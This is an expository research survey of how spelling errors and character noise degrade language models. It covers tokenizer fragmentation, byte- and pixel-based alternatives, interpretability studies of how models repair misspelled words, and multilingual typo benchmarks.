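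Missing capitals can have the same effect as a misspelling. Pawar, Apte and colleagues (2025) note in *Broken Words, Broken Performance* that the Mistral tokenizer has a single token for "Hollywood" but splits "hollywood" into "hol", "ly" and "wood". They also looked for a link between broken words and errors in unaltered text, giving four models seven tasks and scoring each input by how badly the tokenizer had broken up its words. With their best scoring method, inputs that a model got wrong had significantly worse scores than inputs it got right in 17 of the 28 combinations of model and task. They call broken words a weak cause of errors but claim only a correlation. Tokenizers break up rare words more than common ones, and questions with rare words may simply be harder.

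*Adv-BERT* (Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2020) showed that the harm a typo does can depend heavily on which word it is in. BERT classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative with 92.9% accuracy. One typo in a random word reduced this to 86.1%, and one in the word that most influenced the answer reduced it to 69.0%. A typo in the least influential word lowered accuracy by only about a point. The 69.0% is close to a worst case, since a program searched for the most harmful typo. In one sentence it changed "inspire" to "inspird", which BERT's tokenizer splits into "ins", "##pi", "##rd". BERT is small and old by current standards, and larger models recover from such errors much more often.

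### How many words an error rate damages

Suppose each character is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others. A word of *L* letters survives only if every letter is right, which happens with probability $(1-p)^L$. The probability that the word contains at least one error is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^L$$

| Character error rate | 5-letter word | 10-letter word | Sentence of 100 letters |
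|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 63.4% |
| 5% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 99.4% |
| 10% | 41.0% | 65.1% | over 99.9% |

At a character error rate of 1%, 95% of five-letter words are intact, but nearly two-thirds of sentences contain an error. Longer words are more likely to be affected, with "the" containing an error 3% of the time and "development" 10.5%. Since short English words are mostly grammatical, errors fall disproportionately on the words that carry the content.

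The formula assumes that errors are independent, but real ones probably are not. A hurried person may make five typos in one message and none in the next. If errors cluster like this, fewer sentences contain an error than the table shows, but the affected sentences have more errors each.

The formula also helps interpret experiments. An earlier estimate was that roughly one saved prompt in eight contains a typo. If those prompts had 100 letters each, the character error rate would be about 0.13%, and for longer prompts it would be lower still. Researchers often test at 10%, which damages about 40% of five-letter words. Such tests are useful for comparing systems but are a poor guide to what an ordinary typist will experience.

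### How quality falls as noise rises

In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) measured how noise affects nine embedding models and 18 language models. Embedding models turn a sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. Search systems use these models to match queries to documents. The language models had between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). The researchers either replaced a share ε of the characters at random or deleted a share ε of the words, with ε ranging from 0 to 0.5.

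For the embedding models, the score ρ was how well the similarity of two sentences, as the model represents them, agreed with human ratings. The researchers fitted this curve to the results:

$$\frac{\rho(\varepsilon)}{\rho(0)} = A\,e^{-k\varepsilon} + (1-A)$$

The left side is the share of the clean score that remains. *A* is the share that noise can remove, and *k* sets how fast that share is lost. *A* was about 1 for all nine models, so *k* alone describes the decline.

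Across the models, *k* ranged from 1.41 to 1.57 for deleted words and from 5.68 to 8.70 for altered characters. At a noise rate of 10%, the models kept 87% to 89% of their clean scores when words were deleted and 51% to 63% when characters were altered. The curve only roughly summarizes these results, since a *k* of 8.70 implies that 42% of the clean score remains at 10% noise, but every model kept at least 51%.

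Much of the gap between the two kinds of noise arises because character noise affects more words. Altering 10% of characters damages about 41% of five-letter words, while deleting 10% of words affects only that 10%. Going by the curve for deleted words, deleting 41% of words would leave about 54% of the score, which is within the range measured for 10% character noise. By this rough calculation, a misspelled word lowers an embedding model's score about as much as a missing one. That is a poor result, because a human reader can still understand a word with one wrong letter.

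The effect on search was similar. When Tao and colleagues corrupted 10% of the characters in queries to a collection of scientific texts, the embedding models kept 56% to 77% of the score they got on clean queries for ranking the right documents near the top. With 10% of the words missing instead, they kept 92% to 97%.

Tao and colleagues also compared the probabilities that each language model gave to possible next tokens after the clean text and after the noisy text. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and about 0.69 when they don't overlap at all. At 10% noise, it averaged about 0.30 for altered characters and 0.17 for deleted words. Larger models did not do better on this measure. Among the Qwen2.5 models tuned to follow instructions, the divergence under character noise rose from 0.31 at 3 billion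 parameters to 0.36 at 72 billion. But the divergence reflects any change in the predictions, including changes that leave the answer correct, so these results don't show that the larger models made more mistakes.

### Evidence that the tokenizer is responsible

The nine embedding models Tao and colleagues tested responded almost identically to missing words, but their responses to wrong letters varied considerably. The coefficient of variation, the standard deviation across models divided by their mean, was 2.2% for deleted words and 14.2% for altered characters. It was 11.4% for simulated keyboard slips and 10.2% for simulated scanning errors.

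One study proposes that deleting a word removes its tokens and leaves the rest alone, while changing a letter makes the tokenizer split the word again, in a way that depends on the tokenizer. To test this, the researchers counted the token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the clean sequence into the noisy one. Across five tokenizers, altering one character changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, while deleting one word changed 1.0 to 1.7.

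If tokenizers cause the differences between models, models with the same tokenizer should respond alike. They did somewhat, with the coefficient of variation under character noise falling from 14.2% to 5.6% in one group with a shared tokenizer and to 8.6% in another. But models that share a tokenizer often share an ancestor too, so this comparison alone does not establish that tokenizers are the cause.

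A better test kept the models the same and changed only the noise. The researchers corrupted characters in blocks of different sizes, keeping the total share of corrupted characters fixed. Single-character errors land in many different words, while blocks of 12 land in only a few, and the tokenizer leaves the other words intact. As the blocks grew from 1 to 12 characters, the number of changed tokens relative to the length of the text fell from 0.73 to 0.36, and the coefficient of variation fell from 14.3% to 5.6%.

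The researchers also trained CANINE, a model that reads one character at a time, by the same procedure as three subword models. With 10% of characters wrong, CANINE lost 30% of its clean score, while the subword models lost 45% to 51%, or 47% on average. Reading characters therefore removed a little over a third of the loss in this test. The remaining loss is harder to attribute, because replacing this many characters at random also destroys information that no model or person could fully recover. With words missing, all four models lost between 10% and 15%, so CANINE's advantage was specific to spelling.

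The damage depends on the meaning lost as well as the number of tokens changed. Deleting a word moved the sentence's representation about three times as far as character edits that changed the same number of tokens. A misspelled word may keep some of its meaning in the pieces it is split into.

### Fourteen models that differ only in their tokenizer

Existing models differ in training data, size and design as well as tokenizer, so comparing them can't isolate the tokenizer's effect. Altıntaş and colleagues therefore trained 14 models of about a billion parameters with the same design, starting values and mix of training text, but gave each a different existing tokenizer. They asked the models simple multiple-choice questions, such as what the capital of France is, in English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi. Native speakers had written altered versions of each question.

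The table shows relative drops for seven of the tokenizers. "Noise" covers typing slips, scanning errors, deleted characters and missing spaces. The overall figure also includes changes such as accents, scientific notation and unusual character styles.

| Tokenizer | Clean accuracy | Drop, English noise | Drop, noise in other languages | Overall drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 76% | 10% | 18% | 17% |
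| Comma | 84% | 11% | 20% | 22% |
| ByT5 | 80% | 14% | 18% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 16% | 19% | 24% |
| Llama 3.2 | 87% | 15% | 24% | 26% |
| Qwen 3 | 88% | 16% | 23% | 26% |
| Aya | 84% | 19% | 25% | 26% |

The choice of tokenizer alone nearly doubled the accuracy loss on noisy English, from 10% with TokenMonster to 19% with Aya. A large vocabulary did not protect a model. TokenMonster has 32,000 tokens, learned only from English, and Aya has about eight times as many. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that TokenMonster does well because it limits the number of ways it can split the same word, for instance by treating "hello" the same with or without a space before it. However, its model also had the lowest accuracy of the 14 on clean text, so it had less accuracy to lose.

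Differences between neighbouring rows deserve little weight, because the 1,180 English questions cover 42 kinds of change, or about 28 questions for each kind. In some categories, a few models scored better on the altered text than on the clean text, probably by chance.

Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that the tokenizer matters more to robustness than model size. They trained models of 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters with the Llama 3.2 tokenizer, and the average performance drops were 26%, 26% and 22%. They note, however, that noise was the one category where robustness changed with size. Chai and colleagues likewise found in 2024 that larger models were less sensitive to typos but still affected by them. The evidence therefore suggests that both the tokenizer and model size affect how well models handle misspelled text.

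People sometimes write in decorative characters, such as circled or double-struck letters, which look familiar but have different codes from ordinary letters. These caused the largest average drop in the study, 53%, but they are easy to convert to ordinary letters before the text reaches the model. The model with XGLM's tokenizer, which does this, lost only 11%. The conversion can't be undone, so this model cannot reproduce decorative text.

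### Models that read bytes or characters

A model can avoid subwords by reading text as bytes or characters. A byte-level model such as ByT5 reads the bytes in which a computer stores the text. There are only 256 possible bytes, and each English letter takes one. A character-level model such as CANINE reads one unit per character in any script. A typo then changes only one or two units.

The drawback of byte-level models is that they have to process longer sequences. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (Dang, Nakagawa and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison in which 8,192 bytes of text came to 1,732 tokens, so a byte-level model has 4.7 times as many units to process. Most language models use attention, which relates each unit to the others, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. A sequence 4.7 times as long needs about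 22 times as many. Altıntaş and colleagues gave each of their models 100 billion tokens, which covered 471 gigabytes of text with the Gemma 2 tokenizer and only 100 with the byte-level ByT5.

Hierarchical models reduce this cost by grouping the bytes inside the model. MegaByte uses groups of a fixed size. The Byte Latent Transformer bases its groups on how hard the next byte is to predict, so unpredictable passages get more of the computation. H-Net learns where to put the boundaries while it learns to predict text. A small network first produces a vector (a list of numbers) for each byte. H-Net then measures the similarity $\sigma_t$ between neighbouring vectors and converts it into the probability of a boundary:

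$$p_t = \frac{1-\sigma_t}{2}$$

Similarity runs from 1 to −1, so the probability $p_t$ is near 0 when the neighbours are alike and near 1 when they are opposite. A new group begins wherever $p_t$ exceeds one half. The large main network processes one vector per group, and a last stage converts its output into predictions of single bytes. Dang and colleagues changed the training to raise the target group size gradually from 5 bytes to 6.5. The resulting groups averaged 4.4 bytes, so the main network processed about as many units as a model with an ordinary tokenizer. A typo can still move the boundaries, but the model has already processed the individual bytes by then.

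Dang and colleagues tested robustness on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model picks the most sensible of four endings to a passage, so guessing scores 25%. They altered the text in five ways: adding spaces, dropping letters, repeating letters, mixing capitals at random and using only capitals. Both models below trained on the same collection of educational web pages.

| Model | Clean | Dropped letters | Repeated letters | All capitals | Average of the five |
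|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 design, tokens, 1.5 billion parameters | 49.0 | 26.6 | 26.9 | 29.6 | 27.7 |
| H-Net, bytes, 1.3 billion parameters | 54.9 | 28.7 | 29.9 | 39.7 | 31.6 |

The byte-level model, H-Net, scored higher in every column, but whether it was more robust depends on the measure. The relative drop was almost the same for both, 43% for the token model and 42% for H-Net. Guessing would score 25%, and the token model kept 11% of its advantage over guessing, while H-Net kept 22%. Advantage over guessing is the fairer measure when scores are this close to chance. But most of H-Net's lead comes from capital letters. On dropped letters, the change most like a typing error, it led by only 2.1 points, and both models did little better than guessing.

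In *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025), which introduced H-Net, every byte-level model was also more robust on altered HellaSwag than the model with a tokenizer. The byte-level models had trained only on clean text, so their advantage came from the way they read it. The newest comparison, in *Going Deeper With Memories* (2026), found a small gain for a new byte-level design, which averaged 29.00% over clean and altered HellaSwag, against 27.73% for a standard transformer.

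### Models that read pictures of words

People can read a misspelled word partly because it still looks like the right one. Pixel-based models are designed to use this resemblance by converting text into images. PIXEL, from 2023, draws a passage as one long image, cuts it into patches and learns to reconstruct hidden patches. It can analyse text but was not built to write it. PIXAR, from 2024, generates text as images, so it needs a separate program to recognise the letters.

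In *Enhancing Robustness of Autoregressive Language Models against Orthographic Attacks via Pixel-based Approach*, Yang, Lan and colleagues (2025) combined image input with ordinary text output. They drew every entry in a tokenizer's vocabulary as a picture 50 pixels wide and 20 high, with smaller type for longer words. Their model receives these pictures in place of the usual embeddings and predicts the next token as other language models do. Drawing the pictures in advance keeps the extra computation low, because the model only has to look them up.

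The researchers replaced characters in English passages and measured perplexity (lower is better), which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between at each step.

| Share of characters replaced | 0% | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token model | 269 | 18,581 | 63,840 | 79,457 |
| Pixel model | 139 | 185 | 311 | 485 |

These numbers exaggerate the pixel model's advantage. In Yang and colleagues' example, the replacement characters look much like the originals, which is the easiest kind of noise for a model that works from pictures. A swap such as "doctro" changes the picture more. Yang and colleagues also assumed that the tokenizer would cut the noisy sentence exactly as it cut the clean one, which they acknowledge it usually would not do in practice. The pixel model was therefore probably predicting clean words while the token model had to predict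 broken fragments. Both models were also very small and trained for five hours on a single graphics processor. The test shows that pictures preserve information that token IDs lose, but not that a pixel model would cope with ordinary typing errors.

### Why subword tokenizers remain common

Developers long kept subwords mainly because they required less computation, but hierarchical models have weakened that reason. In tests by Dang and colleagues, a byte-level H-Net with 680 million parameters averaged 50.7% on seven clean benchmarks, while a token model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 48.5%. Both models are small, so the comparison doesn't show whether the advantage lasts at the size of commercial systems. The gains on misspelled text have also been modest so far, and larger subword models already recover from many typos.

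Developers can also keep the subwords and make the model less dependent on a single way of splitting each word. BPE-dropout skips some merges at random during training, so the same word appears in different pieces. When Chai and colleagues further trained the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B this way, skipping about 20% of merges often improved its answers to questions about the letters inside words. Skipping 60% or more usually made them worse, possibly because the training was too short. The researchers did not test whether the retrained model handled misspelled text better.

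A model learns its embeddings for one vocabulary, so a developer can't simply swap the tokenizer of a finished model. Many developers of new models also reuse an existing tokenizer, partly out of habit. Meta's OPT models reused GPT-2's tokenizer, and the Pythia models reused GPT-NeoX-20B's, so they split misspelled words the same way the earlier models did.

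## How language models recover misspelled words

A language model can answer correctly even when a typo has broken a word into unrelated tokens. The model never receives the corrected word, so it has to make any repair while processing those tokens.

Language models are stacks of *layers*. Each layer takes in one vector per token and outputs an updated vector for each. Inside a layer, an *attention head* copies information from earlier tokens into the current one, in proportions that add up to 1. A feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately. A *neuron* is one unit of that network, and its output is a single number called its activation. *Ablation* means switching off a component, typically by setting its output to zero, and measuring how the answers change.

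Recording activations gives only correlational evidence, because a neuron that responds to a typo may be helping to repair the word or may be disrupted by the typo. Ablating a component can give causal evidence that it contributes to an answer.

### Joining the pieces of a word

The early layers merge the pieces of a word into one representation, usually at the position of the last piece. *From Tokens to Words* tested this in Llama 2 7B by splitting words that have their own token, such as "cats", into pieces, such as "ca" and "ts". At each layer, it compared the vector of the last piece with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. Around layer 15, the closest embedding was that of the whole word in more than 80% of cases. When the pieces came from a typo, the closest embedding was that of the correctly spelled word in at most about 40% of cases.

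The model merges the pieces of a word in two steps. In the first two or three layers, the last piece draws heavily on the pieces before it. The feed-forward networks then add a vector that resembles the whole word. Ablating only the additions that carried the whole word cut the share of correct matches from 85% to 18%, while ablating the same number at random had almost no effect. With country names cut in two, the model named the right capital 88% of the time, but only 41% after the targeted ablation and 74% after a random one. This evidence is causal, but it comes from correctly spelled words cut in two, not from typos.

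Models also have to combine word fragments when they read clean text. Llama 2's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", according to *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024), and none of these pieces means "north" or "east". Clean text therefore gives models plenty of practice at merging fragments, a skill they also need for misspellings such as "youneg".

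Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, tested an extreme case by feeding three models correctly spelled questions one letter at a time. On a set of easy science questions, Gemma 2 9B lost 3.5 points of accuracy, Qwen 2.5 7B lost 2.3 and Llama 3.2 3B lost 35.8. The researchers then removed the component of each letter's vector that pointed towards the whole word. Accuracy dropped substantially when they removed it from the early layers onward, but hardly at all when they started in the late layers. Blocking attention between letters of the same word in the early layers also reduced word recovery and accuracy.

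Timing seems to matter more than the number of words recovered. At their best layers, Llama had recovered 70% of the words and Qwen 54%, yet Llama lost far more accuracy. In its early layers, Llama had recovered only about a quarter of the words. Removing the words it recovered later did little harm, so they probably came too late to help.

### The search for typo neurons

Tsuji and colleagues looked for the model components that handle typos. They gave ten models a definition and asked for the word, so that "a young swan" should produce "cygnet". From 62,643 pairs of words and definitions, they kept the 5,000 that each model answered correctly with the most confidence (1,000 for the Llama 3 family), so accuracy on clean text was 100%. They then inserted a random letter or digit into the word that mattered most to the answer.

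A typo changes the spelling and usually also increases the number of tokens, so a neuron might respond to either. To separate the two, the researchers made a control set with correct spelling but the same number of tokens as the typo version. "Youneg" has two tokens, so the control splits "young" into "y" and "oung". For each neuron *n*, they averaged the activation *s* at the affected word and just before the answer, and calculated

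$$\Delta_n = s_n^{\text{typo}} - \max\left(s_n^{\text{clean}},\, s_n^{\text{split}}\right)$$

A neuron that responds to any word split into pieces is also active on the control set, so it gets a low score. The researchers called the 0.5% of neurons with the highest scores *typo neurons*.

The location of typo neurons depended on the model family. Gemma 2 had many in the first fifth of its layers and few in the last fifth, while Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 had many in the last fifth. All ten models had many in the middle layers. Earlier research links the first layers with joining tokens into words, the last layers with turning words back into tokens, and the middle layers with using the wider sentence. Tsuji and colleagues concluded that the first and last layers fix typos using nearby tokens and the middle layers use the rest of the sentence. They inferred this from the neurons' positions and did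 not test it by removing the rest of the sentence. With 16 typos in the prompt instead of one, Gemma 2 had fewer typo neurons in its early layers and more in its late ones.

The ablation results below are accuracies with one typo per definition, or none. Every intact model scored 1.00 on clean text.

| Model | Typo, intact model | Clean, random neurons off | Typo, random neurons off | Clean, typo neurons off | Typo, typo neurons off |
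|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 |

The typo neurons matter, because switching off the same number of random neurons did much less harm. But they are not a dedicated spelling-repair circuit, since switching them off also lowered accuracy on clean text. In Gemma 2 2B, accuracy fell from 0.86 to 0.73 on text with typos and from 1.00 to 0.84 on clean text, so the gap between the two narrowed slightly, from 14 points to 11.

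Switching off the typo neurons reduced performance on clean text at least as much as on misspelled text in seven of the ten models. In the other three, the Qwen 2.5 models with 3, 14 and 32 billion parameters, performance on misspelled text fell four or five points more, so those models may have some neurons specialised for typos. Tsuji and colleagues suggest that most typo neurons process grammar and word structure in general. A small repair circuit could still exist among them, because the score used to find typo neurons also picks out neurons that typos disrupt, and the ablation switches off both the repairing and the disrupted neurons.

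Their results for attention heads are weaker. Typos made most of the affected heads spread their attention more widely instead of concentrating on particular tokens. Switching off the top 1.5% of these *typo heads* lowered accuracy on typos from 0.86 to 0.75 in Gemma 2 2B, but switching off random heads also lowered it, to 0.80. In Gemma 2 27B, switching off random heads reduced accuracy more than switching off typo heads, and in the Llama 3 models, switching off either group left the models almost unable to do the task. One typo head in Gemma 2 9B responded to sentence boundaries, which the researchers took as a sign that the typo had disrupted it.

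### Spelling or context

In *Word Form Matters*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025) scrambled the inner letters of long words, turning "relationship" into "relatinioshp", and replaced some or all of the surrounding words with blanks. In three Llama models with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters, they measured how similar the scrambled word's vector was to the original's. When they scrambled a quarter of the inner letters, the similarity was nearly perfect by the last layer. When they scrambled all of them, it reached only about 0.5. Blanking out the surrounding words made almost no difference in either case.

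This seems to contradict Tsuji and colleagues, but the two studies measured different things. Wang and colleagues measured the word's own vector. Their words had at least ten letters, with the first and last in place, so few other words would fit. A model could recover such a word from its letters and still need the sentence to answer a question about it. Their evidence is also partly correlational, because they controlled the scrambling and the context but did not test whether a more similar vector caused better answers. In *From Tokens to Words*, removing the preceding text lowered the share of recovered words only slightly. The evidence for merging in the early layers is therefore stronger than the evidence that the middle layers use context to fix spelling.

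### Six kinds of damage at three levels

In *How Perturbations Propagate* (September 2026), Chan, Liu and colleagues studied how four sizes of GPT-2 and two small Qwen 2.5 models process damaged text. They applied six kinds of damage to 300 Wikipedia passages: random characters, keyboard slips, random tokens, random words, synonyms and shuffled tokens. They measured the effects on the output, on the vectors inside the model and, in the smallest GPT-2, on the attention heads.

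Whether keyboard slips or random token replacements do more harm to GPT-2 depends on how the harm and the noise are measured. At a 30% noise rate, keyboard slips changed more of the model's generated text than random replacements did (0.80 against 0.58, on a scale from 0 to 1), but the model's average loss in predicting the next token was lower for keyboard slips (7.19 against 8.57). The noise rate is also a share of characters for the slips and a share of tokens for the replacements.

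Random characters and keyboard slips left the model's internal vectors least similar to those for clean text. This comparison is correlational and hard to interpret, since a typo adds tokens and shifts everything after it. The fortieth vectors in the clean and noisy runs, for example, may belong to different words.

The researchers also tested the attention heads with activation patching. They replaced one head's output in the damaged run with its output from the clean run and measured how much of the clean behaviour returned. Heads that tend to copy the tokens they attend to restored more of it. But patching requires both runs to have the same number of tokens, so it worked only for random and shuffled tokens. For typos, the study describes what changes inside a model but doesn't show which changes cause the errors or which components repair them.

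### Attention diversion

In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (August 2026), Zhu, Zhang and colleagues argue that a typo breaks a word into unusual fragments, which draw attention away from the tokens the model needs. They call this *attention diversion* and measure it as the share of attention that goes to corrupted tokens. In one arithmetic problem, keyboard slips increased the prompt from 48 tokens to 63, and the fragments received 67% of the attention in four middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B. The model answered 4 instead of 14. This is an extreme case, since the average share for that model was about 10% when letters were swapped in 10% of words.

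The correlational evidence is mixed. Across 4,160 examples that the models had answered correctly on clean text, the models were more likely to answer incorrectly on noisy text when there was more diversion. But fragmentation predicted errors better, and accuracy fell much more on arithmetic problems than on reading questions, even though the arithmetic problems had less diversion.

Zhu and colleagues then ran arithmetic problems with swapped letters through the models and restored the attention pattern from the clean run, the embeddings of the clean tokens, or both. The table shows the share of lost accuracy that each change recovered. Negative numbers mean accuracy fell further.

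| Restored from the clean run | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | −41% | −25% | −59% |
| Token embeddings only | +56% | +25% | −27% |
| Both | +71% | +54% | +45% |

Restoring only the attention made every model worse, significantly so in Llama and Gemma. With clean attention, the model reads the right positions but still finds the wrong tokens there. Diversion is therefore not a separate fault that developers could fix by redirecting attention. Reducing attention to tokens with unusual vectors also lowered accuracy on arithmetic, by up to 31 points. The model probably needs the fragments to reconstruct the word.

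This evidence is causal, but it comes from one task, with 100 problems per model. Restoring both attention and embeddings is nearly the same as giving the model the clean prompt, so a large recovery is unsurprising. In a fourth model, Qwen3.5 9B, typos hurt performance so little that the percentages are too unstable to interpret.

Adding "um" and "you know" lengthened prompts but barely changed accuracy, which supports the claim that fragmentation matters, not just prompt length. A stricter test, which padded clean prompts to the length of noisy ones, gave less clear results. Llama scored 66.2% with padding, 64.2% with keyboard slips and 68.2% with swapped letters, and differences this small could be chance on 500 problems.

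### When repair fails

Repair fails most often when a typo changes information that the model cannot infer from the rest of the prompt. In arithmetic problems with swapped characters, Zhu and colleagues found that 77% of previously correct answers became wrong when a number was changed, compared with 33% when no number was changed. A person could not recover 48 from 84 either, so a changed number often falls outside the definition of noise. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) leaves numerals out of its typos for this reason. The 33% figure is therefore a better measure of how often repair fails.

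The effect of typos depends more on which words they damage than on how much attention those words draw. Zhu and colleagues swapped letters in arithmetic problems that contained an irrelevant sentence. Accuracy fell by 2.5 points when the swaps were in that sentence and by 21 points when they were in the text needed for the answer. Typos in several words do more harm, because each damaged word removes context that could have helped the model recover the others. Averaged over four models and four benchmarks, accuracy fell from 74% on clean prompts to below 40% with typos in 30% of the words, though few people make that many typos.

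When a typo produces another real word, the model has no word fragments to piece back together. *A Robust Text Processing Technique Applied to Lexical Error Recovery*, from 1997, notes that a program cannot detect such errors from its vocabulary alone and needs the context. The earlier example, "weak" for "week", misled 6 of 14 small models. But such errors often do little harm. When Zhu and colleagues replaced words with others that sound the same, Llama 3.3 70B scored 93% on arithmetic, compared with 95% on clean text.

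Short context is a problem mainly when a spelling fits more than one word. "Form" and "from" differ only in the order of their inner letters, and a one-word search query gives no clue to which the user meant. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) found that scrambling inner letters makes relatively few English words indistinguishable, and that context usually shows which word was meant.

Small models are worse at repairing noisy text. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, gave models arithmetic problems one character at a time. Qwen3 32B's accuracy fell from 95.6% to 93.0%, while Qwen3 0.6B's fell from 58.9% to 24.0%. In the definition task, Llama 3.1 8B was 94% accurate after one typo and Llama 3.2 1B was 69% accurate. Large models still lose accuracy, however. Llama 3.3 70B lost one point on arithmetic from keyboard slips but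 13 from swapped letters, and GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 also lost accuracy in the same study.

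## Typing errors in current language models

Most tests of misspelled prompts use English and only a few models. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, tested 18 open models in 12 languages, including Arabic, Bengali, Greek and Russian. The models were base (pretrained only) and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2, in three sizes per family, from 1 to 13 billion parameters.

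A program added simulated typing errors to 10%, 40% or 70% of the words but left numbers unchanged. The tasks were natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither), two sets of multiple-choice questions, grade-school mathematics and translation. The table shows the instruction-tuned models' average scores with typos in 10% of words, and the relative drop from their scores on clean text.

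| Family (billions of parameters) | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (1, 4, 12) | 21.5 (−9.9%) | 48.5 (−5.7%) | 59.1 (−3.7%) |
| OLMo 2 (1, 7, 13) | 16.3 (−9.5%) | 29.2 (−7.9%) | 36.8 (−4.3%) |
| Qwen3 (1.7, 4, 8) | 27.9 (−5.7%) | 44.5 (−8.2%) | 47.2 (−5.7%) |

In Gemma and OLMo, the relative drop shrank as the models grew, mainly because the larger models had more right answers to begin with. The number of points lost, calculated from the table, stayed about the same. The small Gemma model lost about 2.4 points and the large one 2.3, while the small and large OLMo models both lost about 1.7. The large Qwen model lost more points than the small one (2.9 against 1.7).

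These averages combine tasks with very different results. On natural language inference, Qwen's scores hardly changed with typos in 10% of words, and OLMo's fell by less than 10 points even at 70%. On reading questions, Qwen's scores fell from just over 50 to about 45 at 10%. Typos lowered mathematics scores much more. The instruction-tuned Gemma models fell from about 48 to 33 with typos in 40% of words, a relative drop of 31%.

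Instruction tuning raised scores on clean and noisy text alike, but the tuned models often lost at least as many points to noise as the base models did. Zhao and colleagues suggest that tuning on clean prompts leaves models unprepared for noisy ones. A simpler possibility is that the tuned models started with higher scores and so had more points to lose. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised the scores of Gemma and Qwen, but the gap between clean and noisy text stayed nearly the same.

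Simulated typos may understate the effect of real ones at high error rates. The researchers also tested the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model in four languages on misspellings from Wikipedia's edit history. With errors in 10% of words, its mathematics score was about the same with Wikipedia errors (53.3) as with simulated ones (53.8). At 70%, it scored 16.4 with Wikipedia errors and 38.8 with simulated ones. Some of the Wikipedia edits replace a word with one of a different meaning, which would explain part of the difference.

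### Languages and scripts

With typos in 10% of words, Gemma's relative drop in score was 1.5% in German and 2.8% in French, but 9.4% in Hindi, 9.7% in Arabic, 10.6% in Bengali and 11.9% in Russian. Its English score rose by 2%, probably by chance. Zhao and colleagues conclude that models handle typos best in languages that have plenty of training text and use the Latin alphabet.

Their own figures fit this only loosely. Gemma lost nothing in Greek, and OLMo lost less in Greek than in German or French. Qwen lost more in English (5.6%) than in Russian (4.7%). Some benchmarks don't exist in every language, so differences between tasks may explain part of the apparent differences between languages. The direction of translation did matter for Gemma, which coped better with typos when translating from English than when translating into it.

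The study left out scripts that people don't type letter by letter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) notes that most typo research focuses on English and pays little attention to errors specific to Japanese input. In Korean, each key types one letter, called a *jamo*, and the computer assembles the letters into syllable blocks. A typo can turn one valid block into another or break a block into loose letters.

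Lee and Lee (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, simulated typing errors in individual Korean letters (jamo), affecting 5% to 25% of the syllables in 35,030 exam questions. They tested four models with up to 7.8 billion parameters. With errors in 25% of syllables, EXAONE 7.8B lost up to 10 points and Qwen3 4B lost up to 7. Deleting the spaces between words, which makes Korean harder for people to read, barely affected any of the models.

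### Why mathematics seems to lose more

Zhu and colleagues argue that an arithmetic problem usually states each fact only once, while a reading passage often contains several clues to the answer. In their tests, damaging the numbers hurt performance, which supports this. But damaged numbers can't be the whole reason, because performance on mathematics also fell sharply in the multilingual study, which left numbers intact. A word such as "remaining" or "each" can be just as hard to infer from the rest of the problem.

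Another explanation is that errors build up over the steps of a solution. Suppose a typo lowers the chance of getting each step right from 99% to 97%. Accuracy then falls by 2 points on a one-step question, but by 14 points on a problem with eight steps that must all be right, from $0.99^8 = 92\%$ to $0.97^8 = 78\%$. If errors do build up this way, typos should lower accuracy more on harder problems. Zhao and colleagues tested three Qwen3 models in five languages on AIME, a difficult American secondary-school competition, and accuracy generally fell as the typo rate rose. They suggest that harder problems may be even more vulnerable, but the evidence is weak because there were 60 problems per language, so each one accounts for 1.7 points.

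Part of the difference between tasks is a matter of scoring. A model that no longer understands a multiple-choice question can still guess. If it understands a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest with success rate *g*, then

$$\text{accuracy} = k + (1-k)\,g$$

When typos lower *k*, the share of questions a model can solve, by 15 points, its mathematics score falls by the full 15, because guessing a number almost never works. On natural language inference, which has three possible answers, the score falls by only 10, because random guessing recovers a third of the loss.

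For the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, inference was no more stable than mathematics, at least at high typo rates. As the rate of simulated typos rose from 10% to 70%, its mathematics score fell by 15.0 points, from 53.8 to 38.8, and its inference score fell by 12.6, from 55.8 to 43.2. But guessing would score 33.3 on inference, so the model lost 56% of its advantage over guessing on inference, compared with 28% on mathematics. With the Wikipedia errors, it lost more than three-quarters of that advantage on inference and 69% on mathematics.

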